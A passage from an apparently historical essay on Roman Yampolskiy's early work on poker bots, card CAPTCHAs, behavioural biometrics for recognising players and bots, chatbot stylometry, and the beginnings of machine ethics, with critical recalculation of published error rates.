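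For games set in rich fantasy worlds, they suggested disguising the tests as part of the story. A player who wanted a licence to craft items might have to "read engineering blueprints", which would really be a CAPTCHA. They didn't think this would work for poker, where the rules are too specific and the screen too plain to hide a test. Card players would instead get a small device like a pocket calculator, which they called a CAPTCHA token. It would work as follows:

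1. The token and the casino's server share a secret key, *k*. For each minute *t*, both can calculate a code, sₜ = Eₖ(*t*), where E is a standard cipher.
2. The token keeps the code hidden and displays a random number.
3. When the casino asks for the code, the player types the random number on the token's keys.
4. The token shows the code for about a minute, and the player sends it to the casino.

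A program can't press a token's physical keys without special machinery, and the token can only be in one place at a time, so it is hard to pass the work to a changing group of strangers. However, the token shows only that someone is present.

Golle and Ducheneaut proposed a tamper-proof joystick that would cryptographically sign every movement to guarantee that a human was playing. It suits shooting games, where the usual cheat is an "aimbot", a program that aims the player's gun. If the game accepts only signed movements from the joystick, the aimbot cannot send its own.

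The same device wouldn't secure a poker game, because a poker bot's advantage lies in its decisions, and a person can carry those out by hand. The Princeton post had already raised the question of how a casino could tell whether a human player was taking advice from a bot. The bot could be running on a second computer with no connection to the casino, so the operator would have to supervise the player's room to rule it out. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju thought human play was "probably not realistic to achieve".

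### Playing cards drawn as CAPTCHAs

Yampolskiy and Venu Govindaraju, who worked together at the University at Buffalo, proposed building a CAPTCHA into the cards themselves. A bot like WinHoldEm has to read its cards from the screen, which is easy if every king of hearts looks the same. The casino would instead draw each card as a visual puzzle, using distorted text or any other established CAPTCHA technique. A person could still recognize the card, but the two researchers hoped a program could not.

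An ordinary CAPTCHA has six steps, and theirs has four:

| Step | Ordinary CAPTCHA | Card drawn as a CAPTCHA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The computer generates a test. | The computer generates a test whose answer is the card it has dealt. |
| 2 | It shows the test to the player. | It shows the test to the player. |
| 3 | The player tries to solve it. | The player tries to solve it. |
| 4 | The player submits an answer. | The player makes decisions based on what the card seems to be. |
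| 5 | The computer marks the answer. | |
| 6 | The computer reports the result and allows or blocks access. | |

The card test leaves out the steps that would help an attacker. When a website rejects a wrong answer, the bot's programmer learns that the program misread the picture, and thousands of such results can help to improve it. In the card test, the player never submits an answer, so the game never marks one right or wrong. A bot that mistakes a king for a seven plays the hand as if it held a seven. It may fold a winning hand or bet heavily on a losing one, and it loses money without any sign that it misread a card.

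Poker reveals some of this information, however. If a hand reaches a showdown, the casino awards the pot to the best cards, and a bot may be able to infer from the result that it misread something. This weakens Yampolskiy and Govindaraju's claim that a bot can't learn from its mistakes, and they didn't discuss it. But many hands end without a showdown, and a lost pot doesn't show which card the bot got wrong.

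The casino would also have to render the card images on its own server. *Bot, Cyborg and Automated Turing Test* (Yan, 2009) describes a student's CAPTCHA system that sent the correct answer to the player's computer as plain text and turned it into a distorted image there. A bot could ignore the image and read the answer from the network traffic.

Yampolskiy and Govindaraju also argued that the test doesn't interrupt the game, since players have to look at their cards anyway, and that someone who misreads a card can look again. Drawing the shared cards in the same way would keep the test going throughout the hand. They added that a bot's owner couldn't pay strangers to read the cards, because the owner would have no way to check their answers.

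### What the trial showed

Five volunteers, all keen online poker players, tried the cards. After 15 minutes of practice they could identify a card in one second with 99 per cent accuracy. The other 1 per cent were the hardest designs, which took a second or two longer. The volunteers said they noticed the distortion less over time.

Yampolskiy and Govindaraju's trial on people gives some evidence that their test met Naor's condition about human users, at least for enthusiasts. A player who sees all seven cards in a hand would need a second look at one or more of them about 7 per cent of the time, which seems tolerable. But they didn't test any program on the cards, although the design was meant to make programs fail. They relied instead on the general reputation of CAPTCHAs, since any good distortion technique could be used on the cards.

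There was already reason to doubt this. A card has only 13 possible ranks and four suits, so a program has far fewer answers to choose from than with a string of letters. The article also cites a 2005 paper by Chellapilla and colleagues in which, according to its title, computers beat humans at recognising single characters in such tests.

The article ends by predicting that machines will one day perform at a level "indistinguishable from their human counterparts". Yampolskiy and Govindaraju submitted it in January 2007, so it is much earlier evidence than Yampolskiy's 2024 recollection that he realised bots would keep improving. Their fears in 2007 were more modest, though. They described bots as "tireless predators on the weak", meaning beginners losing money at cards, and mentioned AI progress as a limit on how long their test would last.

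### Watching how players use the mouse

In *Battle of Botcraft*, Gianvecchio, Wu and colleagues (2009) did without the test. They used "human observational proofs", in which the game quietly records how each player uses the keyboard and mouse. They worked with World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game in which people run bots to collect virtual gold, which they sell for real money.

Researchers recorded 30 people playing for a total of 55 hours, and a popular bot named Glider playing for 40 hours under ten different configurations. Glider moved the mouse in a perfectly straight line 82 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for people. It finished every drag-and-drop within 0.3 seconds, while people did so 57 per cent of the time. Its keystrokes also came at regular intervals, because it used timers to check on its character.

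The detector was a small neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. It scored each group of four consecutive actions, such as clicks or keystrokes, from 0 for human to 1 for bot. A score above 0.75 counted as a vote for "bot", and the majority of nine votes decided the result. This took 36 actions, or about 40 seconds of play. Gianvecchio and colleagues always tested the network on players or bot configurations that they had left out of its training. It correctly identified the bot in 99.8 per cent of decisions and never classified a person as a bot.

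The perfect score for human players may overstate the detector's accuracy. The researchers tried many combinations of settings on these recordings and chose one that produced no false accusations, so the detector might have done slightly worse on new players. Thirty people, mostly of student age and mostly playing in a laboratory, are also a small sample for a game that had 11.5 million subscribers in 2008. A detector that wrongly accused one in a thousand of those subscribers would accuse 11,500 people.

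A second experiment suggests that the method generalizes beyond Glider. Without retraining, and with only the voting threshold adjusted, the network detected a different bot in a different game, Diablo 2, 86 per cent of the time. It again flagged none of the human players, though there were only five.

Gianvecchio and colleagues expected bot makers to respond by imitating human movements. They claimed only that this would take a lot of work, because a bot would have to get many features right at once while still playing the game. Their method would also miss a person who follows a bot's advice, because the mouse movements would be human, and this limit matters more in poker than in World of Warcraft.

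### Bots with human helpers

Jeff Yan, a security researcher at Newcastle, wrote about partnerships between humans and bots in a paper he first presented at a workshop in 2006. He used the word "cyborg" for a human assisted by a bot or a bot assisted by a human, and argued that no CAPTCHA can tell a cyborg from an ordinary player, because a real person is available to solve the test. The attacker therefore doesn't need any advance in AI. The helper might be the cheat, a friend, a paid worker abroad, or someone at home who looks up from other work when the bot sounds an alert.

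Yan expressed the attacker's cost as a simple product:

C = *f* × *t* × *c*

Here *f* is how often the tests appear, *t* is how long they keep appearing, and *c* is the average cost of solving one. CAPTCHAs keep bots out only if the total cost of solving them is too high to be worth paying. In most games it is worth paying, because *f* has to stay low to avoid ruining the fun and cheap labour keeps *c* low.

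Yan was writing about role-playing and shooting games, but his formula also shows why the card test is clever. Every card is a test, so *f* is very high, yet honest players barely notice. At a second per card and up to seven cards per hand, a helper would spend up to 58 minutes reading cards for every 500 hands and would have to be on call the whole time, which would make a large bot farm expensive to run. One person could still read the cards to a single bot and follow its advice. The argument about untrustworthy strangers doesn't apply in that case, because the person reading the cards wants to win.

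So the card test could at best ensure that a human was present. Yampolskiy and Govindaraju seem to have accepted this. They aimed to exclude independent bots, and wrote that teams of humans and bots could even make games more interesting if everyone had the same chance to use bots, though players who lost money to such a team might have disagreed.

Yan's own solution was to watch how people played. He and his colleagues built a statistical model of how accurately players aim in shooting games, accounting for factors such as distance and whether the target is moving. In early experiments, it separated all the aimbot users from the honest players. But top professionals also aim extremely well, so Yan suggested checking whether a suspect was equally good at the rest of the game.

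### CAPTCHAs and poker bots today

AI can now solve the kinds of CAPTCHA that these researchers had in mind, so a playing card drawn in distorted text would no longer keep out a well-made bot. In 2014 Google reported that one of its neural networks could read the hardest distorted text in the company's own tests with over 99 per cent accuracy. In 2024 Andreas Plesner and colleagues at ETH Zurich solved all the puzzles they tried from a later Google system, in which users pick out images of things like traffic lights.

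Passive observation has lasted better. Plesner's group found signs that the Google system relied heavily on users' cookies and browsing history to distinguish humans from bots. In poker, PokerStars credited tracking players' clicks in 2023 with exposing some fully automated bots. This account comes from Patrickson's *AI Poker Bots*, an October 2026 guide on a website that earns commission from poker rooms.

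The bots have also become much better at poker. Bloomberg's *The Geniuses Who Invented the World's Best Poker Bots* (2024), a podcast transcript, describes a group of Russian students whose program beat entries from Carnegie Mellon and the University of Alberta in computer poker contests in 2012 and 2013. The group let partners run the program for a share of the winnings, and later sold it to anyone who wanted it. When poker sites introduced new defences, the group found ways around them. Kit Chellel, the reporter who tracked them down, told Ryssdal, Hasan and McHenry (2024), in *Poker bots have invaded online gambling*, that he believes anyone who has played online poker has probably faced a bot without knowing it.

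Chellel found that certain private poker clubs were recruiting bots to keep their tables busy at quiet hours, because customers leave when they see empty tables. The Russian group started a company to supply the bots. Rao suspected in 2004 that operators might tolerate bots, but these clubs went further by recruiting them.

Other operators are still fighting bots. Patrickson reports that in October 2026 players on a poker forum flagged 2,587 suspected bot accounts at the site QQPK, which banned 724 accounts in its first sweep. Sites also ban "real-time assistance", in which a person clicks every button but follows advice from software. Such a player is the same as Yan's cyborg. Nobody has found a reliable way to guarantee human play on a home computer.

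GGPoker, another large site, went further that month by banning all third-party poker software, including the popular displays that show statistics about opponents. It also introduced screenshot blocking and anomaly detection, according to *GGPoker Bans HUDs, Adds Security Measures for Players* (Mitchell, 2026). The site scheduled automated warnings to players for 1 December, according to *GGPoker's Dec. 1 third-party tool ban arrives* (Miller, 2026).

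The immediate cause of GGPoker's ban was a different kind of cheating. *Superuser Scandal* (Richards, 2026) reports that attackers had used software to see other players' screens, and therefore their private cards. They allegedly targeted about 30 high-stakes players. One victim estimated that he had lost between $100,000 and $200,000, including $60,000 in 15 minutes. A casino's server sends private cards only to their owner, but this didn't protect the victims because the attackers could see the owner's screen. GGPoker now also flags players whose decisions are right far too often against cards they shouldn't be able to see.

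## Recognising players and bots by how they play, 2006 to 2012

GGPoker looks for decisions so good that they suggest cheating. In his doctoral research, Yampolskiy used players' decisions to check whether the person playing on an account was its usual player. He and Govindaraju then tried the same method on programs. This part of his early work comes closest to treating an AI system itself as a suspect.

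### Intrusion detection by behaviour

A thief with a stolen password can log in as easily as the account's owner. One approach in intrusion detection, the branch of computer security that deals with noticing break-ins, is to tell the two apart by their habits. The software records what the owner normally does, condenses it into a profile, and measures how far each new session departs from that profile. If the distance is above a set threshold, it alerts an administrator. A low threshold catches more thieves but also raises more false alarms when owners behave unusually.

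Researchers had long tried to recognise Unix users by the commands they prefer to type. *Human Computer Interaction Based Intrusion Detection* (Yampolskiy, 2007), a survey that ends with an experiment on poker players, mentions that such a profile may need as many as 15,000 commands to be accurate. This is a form of behavioural biometrics, which recognises people by how they act instead of by their fingerprints or faces. The best-studied kinds measure muscular habits such as typing rhythm. Yampolskiy wanted to use strategy, and a 2002 study by Ramon and Jacobs had already identified players of the board game Go partly by their opening moves.

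Yampolskiy and Govindaraju applied the idea to poker in 2006. *Use of behavioral biometrics in intrusion detection and online gaming* describes their program, which automatically extracted a profile of each player and kept comparing it with the player's current actions. It reported any large deviation to the game server's administrator as a possible security breach.

### Bob's profile

The 2007 paper includes a profile of a player called Bob, which gives the percentage of hands in which he took each action at each stage.

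| Stage | Hands | Folded | Checked | Called | Raised | Check-raised | Re-raised | All-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-flop | 224 | 67% | 7% | 21% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Flop | 68 | 28% | 54% | 32% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 3% |
| Turn | 46 | 24% | 52% | 28% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| River | 33 | 18% | 52% | 33% | 6% | 0% | 0% | 39% |

A player check-raises by checking and then raising after someone else bets, re-raises by raising after another player's raise, and goes all-in by betting every remaining chip. From the flop onwards, the percentages in each row add up to more than 100, presumably because a player can act twice in one round, for example by checking and then calling.

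Yampolskiy pointed out that an expert could read any player's style from their profile. Bob's profile in the table, for example, shows that he folds two-thirds of his hands before the flop and seldom raises, but bets all his chips in 39 per cent of the hands he plays to the river.

He called the profile a 24-dimensional vector, or a list of 24 numbers, but seven actions at four stages make 28. He left out the number of hands, which he used only to judge whether there was enough play to trust the profile, but this doesn't explain the difference because the number of hands isn't among the 28. Dropping one of the seven actions would give 24, though he doesn't mention doing this. The calculations below use all 28.

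### Measuring the distance

Yampolskiy compared profiles by their Euclidean distance, which extends the ordinary distance between two points on a map to any number of dimensions. If the stored profile is the list *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and the new one is *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, the distance is

*d* = √[(*x*₁ − *y*₁)² + (*x*₂ − *y*₂)² + … + (*x*ₙ − *y*ₙ)²]

Suppose that someone plays a session on Bob's account and behaves like Bob after the flop but more boldly before it. The new player folds 47 per cent of hands instead of 67, calls 31 per cent instead of 21, and raises 14 per cent instead of 4. All the other figures stay the same, so

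*d* = √[(67 − 47)² + (21 − 31)² + (4 − 14)²] = √600 ≈ 24.5

Yampolskiy's threshold was 75, so the bolder player, who is well below it, raises no alarm. The threshold must refer to percentages, as used here, because two profiles made of fractions between 0 and 1 could be at most about 5.3 apart. To reach 75, the squared gaps have to add up to 5,625, which is equivalent to a gap of about 14 percentage points in each of the 28 cells.

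Suppose the new player also never goes all-in on the river. That one cell adds 39², or 1,521, and the distance rises to 46. But Bob's 39 per cent is only 13 hands, while the changes before the flop involve dozens. Euclidean distance gives a percentage based on 33 hands the same weight as one based on 224, although the first depends far more on luck.

Bob's own table gives an estimate of the effect of luck. If he played another 224 hands in the same style, and each hand were independent, the new profile would typically be about 34 away from the old one. About half of the squared distance would come from the river. After a new session of only 25 hands, with three or four reaching the river, the typical distance would be about 75. Bob would then be as likely as not to set off an alarm on his own account, so the system needs many more hands before it can judge whether the player is Bob. By then,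 a thief may already have lost the account's money to a partner at the same table.

Mahalanobis distance, a standard alternative, can reduce this problem by giving less weight to features that vary a lot. *Similarity Measure Functions for Strategy-Based Biometrics* (2008) proposed a measure that used expert knowledge of the game, and reported that it did better than either standard distance. A companion paper, *Dissimilarity functions for behavior-based biometrics*, tested two tailored measures and found that one was better.

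### The verification experiment

In 2007 Yampolskiy tested the Euclidean version on 30 stored profiles, which he called signatures. He compared each signature with a second profile from the same player and with one from another player chosen at random, making 60 comparisons in all. At a threshold of 75, the program was right in 47 of them (78.33 per cent), while guessing would have been right in about half.

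The paper gives two error rates. The false accept rate, the share of impostors who get through, is 13.33 per cent (8 users). The false reject rate, the share of genuine players turned away, is 8.33 per cent (5 users). But Yampolskiy divided both numbers by all 60 comparisons. By the usual definitions, the 8 false accepts should be divided by the 30 impostors and the 5 false rejects by the 30 genuine players:

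| | Accepted | Rejected | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 genuine players | 25 | 5 | 16.7% false rejects |
| 30 impostors | 8 | 22 | 26.7% false accepts |

More than a quarter of the impostors got through, and the system would have challenged one genuine player in six. Both rates are twice the published ones.

Yampolskiy's statement that the program "positively verified" 28 users also doesn't fit the paper's other figures. If the program wrongly rejected 5 of the 30 genuine players, it verified 25 of them, and adding the 8 impostors it let in makes 33 acceptances. The overall accuracy doesn't depend on the 28, since 60 comparisons minus 13 errors leaves 47 correct.

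The sample is also small. With 30 impostors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the false accept rate runs from about 14 to 44 per cent. Yampolskiy noted that the best threshold depends on how many errors of each kind an operator can tolerate, but he didn't describe choosing the threshold of 75 on one group of players and testing it on another. If he chose it because it worked well on these 60 comparisons, the error rate would probably be higher for new players.

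In the paper's survey, strategy appears to be among the weaker ways to verify someone. Published accuracies ranged from 94.7 to 100 per cent for typing rhythm, 98.25 to 100 per cent for mouse movements and 53 to 78.33 per cent for game strategy. These results come from different experiments, so the comparison is only rough. But strategy is easier for a casino to track, because the server already records every decision and needs no access to the player's keyboard or mouse.

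### Why most alarms would be false

Half of the comparisons in the experiment involved an impostor. In a real casino, stolen accounts would be much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. The share of alarms that are real is

(*b* × *h*) ÷ [(*b* × *h*) + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

where *b* is the share of sessions that involve an intruder, *h* is the share of intruders who set off an alarm, and *f* is the share of genuine players who do. The corrected figures from the experiment give *h* = 22/30 and *f* = 5/30.

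Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 sessions involve an intruder. The system would catch about 73 of these intrusions and raise false alarms in 16,650 of the 99,900 honest sessions. Only 0.4 per cent of the alarms would be real, so an administrator would investigate about 228 accounts to find one intruder. Even at the paper's lower error rates, only about 1 per cent of alarms would be real.

This base-rate problem affects any search for something rare. For half of the alarms to be real, the system could challenge only about one honest session in 1,360, instead of one in six. The experiment was far too small to measure an error rate that low.

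An operator could wait for three alarms in a row before acting. If the errors in different sessions were independent, this would raise the share of real alarms to about 8 per cent, but the system would catch only 39 per cent of intruders, and only those who stayed for three sessions. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a player who has changed style for good will trigger the alarm every time. A simpler answer is to make the alarm's consequences mild, for instance by asking the player for a password or a code from a phone, so that the system only has to narrow down whom to check.

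*Software Engineering Challenges of Deep Learning* (2018) describes an attempt to build a detector that would let a poker company lock bots' accounts quickly. Two or three consultants worked with one or two of the company's experts. They used records of play, internet addresses, hardware details and the timing of clicks. Combining these should help, because a bot has to disguise all of them at once. The early results were promising, but the company cancelled the project because nobody could predict how well the final product would work.

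### From people to programs

A player's stored profile can reveal that someone else, possibly a bot, has taken over the account. But if a bot has played on the account since it opened, the profile is the bot's own, and its play will match. To find such a bot, an operator has to compare the account's play with profiles of known bots. Specialists call this identification, which means picking a user out of many candidates. The 2007 experiment tested verification, which only checks whether users are who they claim to be.

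Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2007) extended their work to both tasks in *Behavioral biometrics for recognition and verification of game bots*. They argued that as programs approached human ability and intelligence, it would become necessary to confirm a program's identity just as one confirms a person's. The following April they presented *Behavioral biometrics for verification and recognition of malicious software agents* (Yampolskiy and Govindaraju, 2008) at a conference on technology for homeland security. They warned that as artificial agents improved, so would the chances of using them to undermine homeland security.

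Both papers' abstracts report that experiments showed the method to be feasible, but give no accuracy or error rates. Bots may be easier to recognise than people, since a simple program follows fixed rules and doesn't get bored or angry. But buyers of WinHoldEm wrote their own playing formulas, so two copies of the same program could have quite different profiles, and one owner could change a bot's style in an afternoon.

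In both papers, the danger comes from the people who use the programs, not from the programs themselves. A "malicious" agent is one that people use to attack others or to help them do wrong, and the remedy is to identify it.

*When good chatbots go bad* (Nowak, 2012), a journalist's account, similarly describes Yampolskiy as a keen online poker player who, as a doctoral student, saw the usual signs of a bot in many of his opponents. He monitored them and came to believe that bots took up half or more of the seats. He objected that the bots shared their cards, and he expected them to drive people away from the game. The article appeared a year after Yampolskiy's paper on AI safety engineering, but it links poker to recognising bots without mentioning any danger to humanity. Nowak may have left this out because the article was about criminal chatbots.

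Yampolskiy's estimate that half the players were bots was informal, and he had no way to confirm which of his opponents were programs. If he was right, the base-rate problem would almost disappear, and a bot detector with the same error rates as the 2007 experiment would be right in about four alarms out of five.

Other researchers were using different signs to tell people from programs. Virginia Tech (2010) announced an award for Daphne Yao and her former student Deian Stefan, who had built a system called "Telling Human and Bot Apart". It used the rhythm of keystrokes to detect malicious software that pretended to be someone typing. Keystroke rhythm would not expose a poker bot whose owner clicked the buttons by hand, but a profile of the bot's strategy might.

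### Imitating a profile

Someone might fool a system that recognises players by their habits by copying those habits. Yampolskiy thought this would be hard without intimate knowledge of the victim's behaviour but possibly "very straightforward" with it, and he advised operators to encrypt stored profiles. Encryption gives limited protection in poker, because everyone at the table can watch how a player bets. An opponent who kept records for long enough could reconstruct most of that player's profile.

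In a later book chapter, *Game playing tactic as a behavioral biometric for human identification*, Yampolskiy and Govindaraju (2010) examined ways to fool their system and a method for generating artificial poker data. A person who imitates another player has to suppress their own habits for hours. A program could choose its actions at random in the same proportions as that player, although it might play worse poker as a result. Behavioural profiles are therefore weaker against bots than against human thieves, unless matching the profile costs the bot more than it can win.

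### Artimetrics

Yampolskiy wanted to identify artificial entities in general, including those that didn't play games, and named the subject "artimetrics". In *Artimetrics*, Yampolskiy and Gavrilova (2012) defined it as the study of how to identify, classify and authenticate robots, software and virtual reality agents. They expected society to need it for the same reasons it had adopted biometrics for people, chiefly security threats and financial fraud. Their examples included soldier robots, museum guides and avatars, the figures that represent users in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

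*Evaluation of face recognition algorithms on avatar face datasets* (2011) tested systems designed for human faces on avatars and found accuracies from 53.57 to 79.9 per cent. Users can redesign an avatar at any time, so its face is even less permanent evidence of identity than a playing style. In *Virtual Sleuths to Unmask Online Villains*, published by Live Science, Yampolskiy called his group's tools experimental. He predicted basic systems within a year or two and one that combined appearance with behaviour in about five years.

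The article also suggested that companies might use such profiles to follow consumers from one website to another. Casinos could defend profiling as protection for their customers, but a marketing company would use the same information without suspecting anyone of wrongdoing.

Artimetrics is mostly a security project. It could detect an impostor or a hacked robot if the behaviour changed enough. It might also detect a robot that had malfunctioned, which would be a safety problem. But recognising an agent, even perfectly, doesn't necessarily show whether it is dangerous, because the profile of a program that has always behaved harmfully will contain harmful behaviour.

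### The writing style of chatbots

Scholars have long used writing style to settle disputes over who wrote a text, such as the *Federalist* papers that both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison claimed. *Evaluation of authorship attribution software on a Chat bot corpus* (Ali, Hindi and Yampolskiy, 2011) applied this method to chatbots' conversation logs and reported that identifying chatbots this way was feasible.

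A follow-up, *Linguistic Profiling and Behavioral Drift in Chat Bots* (Ali, Schaeffer and Yampolskiy, 2012), examined whether a chatbot's style stayed the same over the years. It used transcripts from the Loebner Prize, a contest in which judges talk with programs and score them on how well they converse. The researchers removed names, dates and everything the judge had written. They then trained a support vector machine, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, on text from 11 chatbots. For each test file, it rated how confident it was in each chatbot as the source and chose the one with the highest rating.

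They tested three chatbots, Alice, Jabberwacky and Jabberwock, on transcripts from several years between 2001 and 2011. The program recognised Alice fairly consistently, except in 2005. It failed to identify Jabberwacky in 2001 and was right 40 per cent of the time in 2005. Its accuracy varied most for Jabberwock, from zero in 2001 and 2004 to 91 per cent in 2011. When the researchers trained the program on only the three chatbots, it identified Jabberwacky correctly every year but still missed Jabberwock in 2001 and 2004.

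Ali and colleagues concluded that some chatbots' styles drift, and suggested that Jabberwock's vocabulary had improved until it had a style of its own. The 11 baseline chatbots came from the group's 2011 study, so the training text probably dated from about that year. A simpler possibility is that the program recognised Jabberwock in 2011 because it had been trained on the same version. That would still be evidence of drift, but it wouldn't show that Jabberwock had become more distinctive. The perfect score for Jabberwacky is also less impressive with three candidates, since a program that tended to answer "Jabberwacky" in unclear cases would get that result and miss Jabberwock too.

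The evidence is thin. For some contests the researchers had only one four-kilobyte file, about 700 words, and they acknowledged that they needed more data for reliable results.

A person's style usually drifts gradually, and a system can keep updating the profile to follow it. Yampolskiy told Nowak that his group could do the same with a bot that learned over several years. But if someone suddenly replaced all its source code, it would be "a completely different bot", and they couldn't do much about it. A program's name is therefore poor evidence of how it will behave after an update, and so is any safety test that an earlier version passed. Gordon had tried to solve this testing problem by making her agents check themselves again whenever they learned something.

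### Picking out chess players

In the 2007 survey, Yampolskiy judged that playing styles were distinctive enough to verify a user's claimed identity but not to identify an unknown user, unless the set of possible users was extremely small. Later work showed that this was too pessimistic, at least for chess. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style* (2021), McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues picked individual players out of thousands.

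They trained a neural network on games by 16,181 players from the website Lichess, instead of choosing the features of a profile by hand as Yampolskiy had. The network turns the positions before and after each move into a list of 320 numbers, then combines a player's moves in one game into a list of 512 numbers. During training, it learns to place the lists for games by the same player close together and those for games by different players far apart. A player's profile is the average of the lists for their games.

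To identify an unknown player, the researchers averaged 100 of that player's games and looked for the closest profile among 2,844 candidates, each based on 100 other games. They tested this on 578 players whose games the network had never trained on. The method identified the right player 86 per cent of the time, compared with 0.04 per cent for random guessing. The researchers had removed the first part of each game because many players repeat openings they have memorised. With the openings included, accuracy rose to 98 per cent, but a much simpler method that used only five opening moves reached 93 per cent.

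The network did even better when all the candidates had similar ratings, so it wasn't just sorting people by skill. Accuracy fell to 54 per cent with 41,184 candidates. A network trained only on amateurs identified top players about 31 per cent of the time.

The chess network's accuracy was only slightly higher than Yampolskiy's 78.33 per cent, but its task was much harder because it had 2,844 possible answers and his program had two. The chess task was easier in one way, because the unknown player was always among the candidates and the network never had to reject them all. A thief using a poker account may be someone the casino has no record of. The study also doesn't give the kind of false alarm rate needed for the base-rate calculation.

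Chess profiles raise a more immediate privacy concern. McIlroy-Young and colleagues warned that their method could link a player's anonymous account to a public one, and that the people this could harm the most are often the least powerful. One defence is to play different openings on each account. When they split one person's games as White by the first move, the two groups looked about as different as games by two separate people. The same tactic would also help a banned cheat return under another name.

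### Recent work on games and AI agents

Researchers are still developing the kind of check that Yampolskiy proposed for poker. *Account Consistency from Gameplay Traces* (2026) examines whether the same player is using an account in the shooting game Counter-Strike 2. Such a check could catch account thieves and "boosters", skilled players who log in as someone else to raise that person's ranking.

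Security companies now want to use behaviour to recognise AI agents outside games. TechTarget, a trade publication, describes software that runs in the background on company networks and monitors how each user acts to distinguish agents from people. This is close to what Yampolskiy and Govindaraju had in mind in 2008, but the programs to be detected are now much better at imitating people.

*BEACON* (2026), which presents a large collection of gameplay data for research of this kind, treats imitation and changes in players' habits as open problems. A bot might learn to reproduce the curve of a particular player's aim, and nobody has yet measured how easily such copies would fool a detector. Researchers will also need recordings of the same players over months or years to find out how fast their habits change.

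## Machine ethics from 2000 to 2011

Yampolskiy's early research could help show which program was playing, but it did nothing to make the program behave well. During the same years, a small group of philosophers and computer scientists tried to do this by giving machines moral principles. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop had used the phrase "machine ethics" in 1987, but steady work began around 2000, when Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser published "Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent". Allen, a philosopher who had mostly studied animal minds, recalled in an interview for the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010) that he first asked whether a computer could work out what ethical theories such as Kant's or Bentham's require.

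### Why product safety seemed too little

Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, started from driverless trains, which were already running at airports and on some metro lines. They asked whether the software should take it into account if such a train went out of control and its computer had information that there were five workers on one track and a child on the other.

Allen and colleagues based their main argument on the complexity of modern machines. Hundreds of engineers, often at different companies, contribute parts to a machine, so perhaps nobody fully understands how it will respond to something new. If designers can't foresee a situation, they can't program the right response to it. Neither a toaster that catches fire nor an autonomous system that unknowingly causes harm is to blame, but this is no comfort to the victim. Allen and colleagues concluded that such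 a system must recognise the harm its actions might do and choose accordingly, which they called "something more than traditional product safety".

Fox had argued for active safety management on similar grounds, but he wanted to keep a human supervisor, while Allen and colleagues wanted machines that could govern themselves.

They said that advanced robots would not enslave or exterminate people. One of their examples was Allen's credit card, which stopped working when he tried to buy fuel almost 2,000 miles from home. The company's computer had flagged the purchase as suspicious, the kind of false alarm that Yampolskiy's poker system would have raised constantly. This was only a nuisance, but they asked how people would feel if an automated medical system refused a relative a life-saving operation. In *The Future of Moral Machines* (2011), Allen still doubted that superhuman machines were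 coming soon, as Yudkowsky's Friendly AI had assumed they were.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, wanted to prevent harm from autonomous machines, but they also hoped that programming ethics into machines would improve ethics. Many ethical theories list several duties without explaining what to do when they conflict. In *How Machines Can Advance Ethics*, published in Philosophy Now, the Andersons say this problem was a major reason the ethicist on their team became interested in machine ethics.

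### Moor's four classes

James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, gave the field its best-known classification in 2006. He explained it again in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007) and, for general readers, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*. The classes are:

- Ethical-impact agents: machines whose actions have good or bad consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
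- Implicit ethical agents: machines whose design prevents bad outcomes without any moral reasoning. Moor's examples include cockpit devices that warn pilots when the ground is too close.
- Explicit ethical agents: machines that apply general ethical principles to different situations and can resolve conflicts between them. Moor imagined a robot that would decide whom to help first after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina.
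- Full ethical agents: beings that make and often justify moral judgements, and also have consciousness, intentions and free will. A normal adult human is the standard example.

Another of Moor's implicit agents is a cash machine. It checks the customer's balance and enforces a daily limit, which helps to prevent theft, but it has no representation of theft or of why theft is wrong. Moor noted that the considerations designers build into such agents typically concern safety or security. A casino server that sends private cards only to their owner is therefore an implicit ethical agent under his scheme. Weld and Etzioni's planner is harder to place, because it uses explicit rules but has no representation of their purpose. Moor accepted that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be a matter of degree.

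He wanted researchers to work on explicit agents. He thought full agents were too ambitious, at least for the time being, and that to aim only for implicit ones was "to be content with too little". Yampolskiy's 2011 proposal in effect reversed this preference.

Moor also answered several objections to explicit agents. Critics said that a machine without consciousness or free will can't do ethics, and he replied that a chess program has neither and still plays good chess. They also said that there is no algorithm for ethics, and he replied that people manage without one and a machine could use whatever procedure they use. Moor thought the most serious objection was that computers lacked common sense, which ethics constantly requires. He could only answer that a robot might do well enough in a limited set of situations.

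The Andersons preferred explicit agents because such agents can justify what they do. A machine that follows a principle can cite it when someone challenges a decision, and can apply it to cases its programmers never considered.

### Top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches

Allen, Wallach and Smit distinguished three ways of building a moral machine. In a top-down approach, designers choose an ethical theory or a set of rules and turn it into a program. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns right from wrong from examples, rewards or simulated evolution. A hybrid approach starts with some rules or values and adjusts them through experience.

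Charisi, Dennis and colleagues point out in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) that the top-down approach lets engineers check the program before they release it. (Yampolskiy was a co-author, six years after he had called machine ethics a wrong approach.) But ethical principles are abstract, and a program needs a precise version of each. "Do no harm" might have to become a list of sensor readings, which would leave out much of what people mean by harm. Rules may also conflict. A machine that is instead meant to produce the best consequences has to predict them and put a value on each, which can take more computing than it has time for.

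With bottom-up learning, designers do not have to write the rules, but the machine may learn the wrong ones. It may also fail in situations unlike those it learned from, and designers may find it hard to tell what it has learned.

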